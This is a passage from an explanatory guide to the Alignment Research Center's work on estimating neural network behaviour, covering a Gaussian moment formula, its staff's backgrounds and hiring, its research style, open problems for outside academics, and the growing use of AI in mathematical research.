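E[ReLU(Y)²] = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below z. The K = 2 version also needs the first Hermite coefficient, which is Φ(μ/σ).

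A network with one hidden layer is a good first check, because both versions should give the exact means. For a wide network with four hidden layers, doubling the width should reduce the mean squared error by about half for K = 1 and by about three quarters for K = 2. The paper's Python code is public, so readers can compare their results with its output.

### Where the researchers trained

The Alignment Research Center's *Full-time researchers* page lists five people: Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Winer. Christiano has a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley. His subject was statistical learning theory, according to *Paul Christiano*, a profile by MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. According to METR's *Paul Christiano*, he was in Berkeley's computer science theory group. He later gained practical experience running OpenAI's language model alignment team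 and leading the research for a well-known paper on training models from human preferences.

A visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, describes Winer as a physics postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. A graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation partly supported the work on random networks by Wilson Wu (not Gabriel Wu, of Wu and Hilton). Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* was his doctoral thesis in computer science. Aaronson, who wrote the paper with Dunbar on wide networks as a baseline, is a complexity theorist best known for his work on quantum computing.

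These careers suggest that training in theoretical computer science or physics is good preparation, and that earlier work on AI alignment isn't essential. But the sample is small and includes only people who succeeded, and ARC selects its staff partly for theoretical ability. We therefore can't tell from it how people with other backgrounds would do, or how many with similar training tried and gave up. The White-Box Estimation Challenge has offered one way to join the work without credentials.

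### How ARC hires

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center looked for people who had designed algorithms, proved theorems or formalised concepts, and who had a broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science. It was also open to applicants with no research background. According to its current hiring page, most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background in a subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science. Experience with machine learning helps, but the centre does not require it.

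The Alignment Research Center's 2025 notice, *Researcher (expression of interest)*, describes the application process for theorists. Applicants take a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles at home, then have a half-hour phone call and a one-day interview at the office. Practice at solving unfamiliar problems is probably better preparation for the test than reading every paper in the table.

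Most team members first join ARC as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks. In 2025 ARC expected to invite between a third and a half of its visitors to stay full-time. It offered most people salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 and could sponsor visas. It expected to hire people directly into permanent roles only if they had a clear research record.

### What the work is like

The 2025 notice compares the work to academic research in pure mathematics, theoretical computer science or machine learning. Most team members worked on their own problems and spent about a quarter of their time collaborating. The team also met weekly, often to discuss which problems deserved attention, and expected new members to contribute.

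*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes a two-week visit to ARC in late 2025 by someone with a background in statistical physics, who worked on small projects chosen to suit that background. It compares ARC to a university computer science lab. The daily work was "astonishingly concrete", and much of it was spent arguing at a whiteboard about hard combinatorics problems. The visit was short and the visitor enjoyed it, so the account gives little sense of what it is like to be stuck on one problem for months.

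The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a method that relies heavily on counterexamples. ARC says it is dissatisfied with an algorithm if it can see any plausible way for it to fail eventually. This lets researchers reject most ideas on paper. They need to invent examples like the graph with one heavy edge, which ruined the combined estimate for Hamiltonian cycles. ARC accepts that the method may miss approaches that work only because real models have helpful structure.

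### Problems for outside academics

Researchers can contribute without joining the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Winer says the search for mechanistic estimators is easy to divide because academics in different fields each understand their own class of functions well. One could extend the work on random networks to transformers, another could study Turing machines, and a third could take a problem from condensed matter physics. ARC says it still learns something important from each new case.

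Wu and colleagues suggest other settings, such as the average behaviour of cellular automata (grids of cells that follow simple local rules). These problems require little knowledge of AI alignment. Contributions can also be small, and they thank Ekene Ezeunala for work on the Hermite coefficients of a single activation function. According to the Alignment Research Center, visitors and outside collaborators, as well as staff, analysed the small trained networks in *AlgZoo*.

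Other parts of the programme are harder for outsiders to take on. Winer thinks estimation with real data now involves well-defined technical questions, but ones that require too much background. He expects ARC could separate out some manageable pieces with more work. The most neglected part of the agenda, according to Winer, is deciding what behaviour a model should aim for. This requires knowledge of both ARC's methods and the wider alignment field, and few people have both.

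### Research with language models

In 2026 Christiano wrote that language models could increasingly automate ARC's technical work. At that point, automation meant that researchers used AI assistance extensively. He wanted to hire an automation lead to build better tools, secure access to models and computing power, and make ARC's use of AI more systematic. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed what appears to be this job, with a salary of $200,000 to $600,000. According to the listing's AI-generated summary, the lead would build systems for difficult mathematical research tasks and test new models on them.

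Models have improved quickly at research mathematics. In February 2026, entrants in a challenge called First Proof had a week to solve ten research-level problems with AI. The mathematicians who set the challenge chose problems that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that models solved more than half, with varying degrees of autonomy. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI claimed to have solved six, and cautions that how the problems were solved matters a lot. OpenAI's internal model produced the proof about random k-SAT later that year.

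Kearns and Roth (2026), in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, say that AI tools can turn a high-level sketch into a rigorous proof. The mathematician Aaron Pixton mainly uses them to write code for examples that are too messy to calculate by hand. In August, Pixton (2026) judged that their effect on his understanding of mathematics had become positive that year but was still relatively small. This is one mathematician's judgment, and the models have changed since.

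This probably makes programming and routine algebra less of a barrier for newcomers. For example, a language model wrote the code for 504aldo's entry in the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Tasks like this suit automation because a program can measure an estimator's error and count its operations.

No program can yet check whether an estimator is mechanistic. For example, you can't tell from the score of 504aldo's entry that the method relies partly on constants fitted to public networks. Researchers still need to understand a proposed method well enough to notice this kind of fitting, even if a model wrote both the code and the proof.
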